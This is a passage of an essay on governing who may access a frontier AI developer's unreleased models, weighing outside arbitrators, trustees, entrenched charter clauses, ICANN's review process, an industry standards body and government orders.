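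Stanger draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same board. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. She concludes that a company can always limit the remit and lifespan of an overseer it set up.

For changes to access rules, Stanger has the better argument. Darmon and Reed want to guide millions of judgments a day, which requires speed and close contact with the engineers. A committee might pass only a few dozen rule changes a year, so an outside arbitrator would have time to read them all. The arbitrator would need to restrain the company's own leadership, so full-time employees are a poor choice for the role. An internal court could still hear appeals from employees and customers whose access requests the company had refused. Published opinions would show outsiders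 how the approvers interpret the criteria and make it easier to spot exceptions that had turned into a new rule.

An outside reviewer can still be ineffective. BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen* describes how legal expense, limits on who may complain and years of delay restrict access to ICANN's independent review. The review panels can declare that ICANN broke its bylaws but often can't order the result the complainant wanted. The example developer's arbitrator avoids this last problem because a disputed change stays out of the permission system until she allows it, so she doesn't have to order anyone to act.

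The draft also separates powers more broadly. The committee makes rules, the approvers apply them, and the arbitrator settles disputes. The trustees are the weak point because they choose both the auditor and the arbitrator, so two captured trustees could in time undo all three outside checks. Splitting the appointments would be safer, but a small company may struggle to find enough qualified people who take none of its money.

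An industry-wide body could supply some of these devices. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. No single chief executive would control its appointments. Stanger objects that the industry would still be overseeing itself, and that the body would test models without changing who controls them. She would prefer a separate network of AI systems, set up by civil society and hosted by institutions such as public libraries. This network could give people an alternative to the large developers, but it would not determine who inside those companies can use an unreleased model.

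### Rigidity, bad rules and governments

Critics could object that an amendment rule modelled on constitutions is too slow for AI. ICANN's board adopted the latest Fundamental amendments on 3 May 2026, and its community took two months to approve them, with four of the five bodies in favour by 3 July, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). The dispute over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, from the government's directive to the model's return.

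The draft reduces the delay by protecting principles that don't mention particular models. Four votes can change the list of covered models, the length of a grant or the customer tiers, unless the change has a protected effect. Three trustees can also decide faster than five bodies that have to consult their members. But a developer that waits 14 days to open a version to a new group may still lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the draft has no remedy for that unless competitors adopt similar rules.

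The objection that entrenchment preserves bad rules is harder to answer. Suppose clause 5 proves to be a mistake because outside evaluators keep leaking information. Two trustees could block its repeal for years, perhaps because their own influence depends on it. As a partial remedy, modeled on ICANN's temporary pause, the charter could let five committee members and one trustee suspend any clause except clauses 4 and 9 once, for up to six months, after which it would return automatically. The developer could then see how it manages without the rule. But a chief executive who won over a single trustee could also use this power to escape the rule for six months, so it should exclude clause 5 as well, even though that leaves the evaluators' leaks unsolved.

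Governments can override all of these devices. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that the American constitution's protection of free speech limits what officials can do to the documents that set out developers' values for their models. A law dictating the political content of such a document would probably fail in court. But officials may require factual disclosures, refuse to buy a model, or regulate conduct in ways that affect the document only incidentally. Most access rules govern conduct, namely who may use or copy a system, so a developer would probably have a weaker claim to free-speech protection for them. The export-control directive of June 2026 also showed that a company may have very little time to make such a claim.

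The example developer's charter can't authorise it to disobey a lawful order, but it can prevent executives from using official pressure as an excuse. It could require the company to log every order, show it to the auditor and the trustees unless the law forbids this, and restore the previous rule when the order ends. A request without legal force, like the one OpenAI received that month, would go through the same procedure as any other proposed change. These requirements wouldn't help if a government lawfully and secretly ordered the company to reserve its best model for a few officials. Only a legislature or a court could restore anyone else's access, and it would first have to find out about the order.
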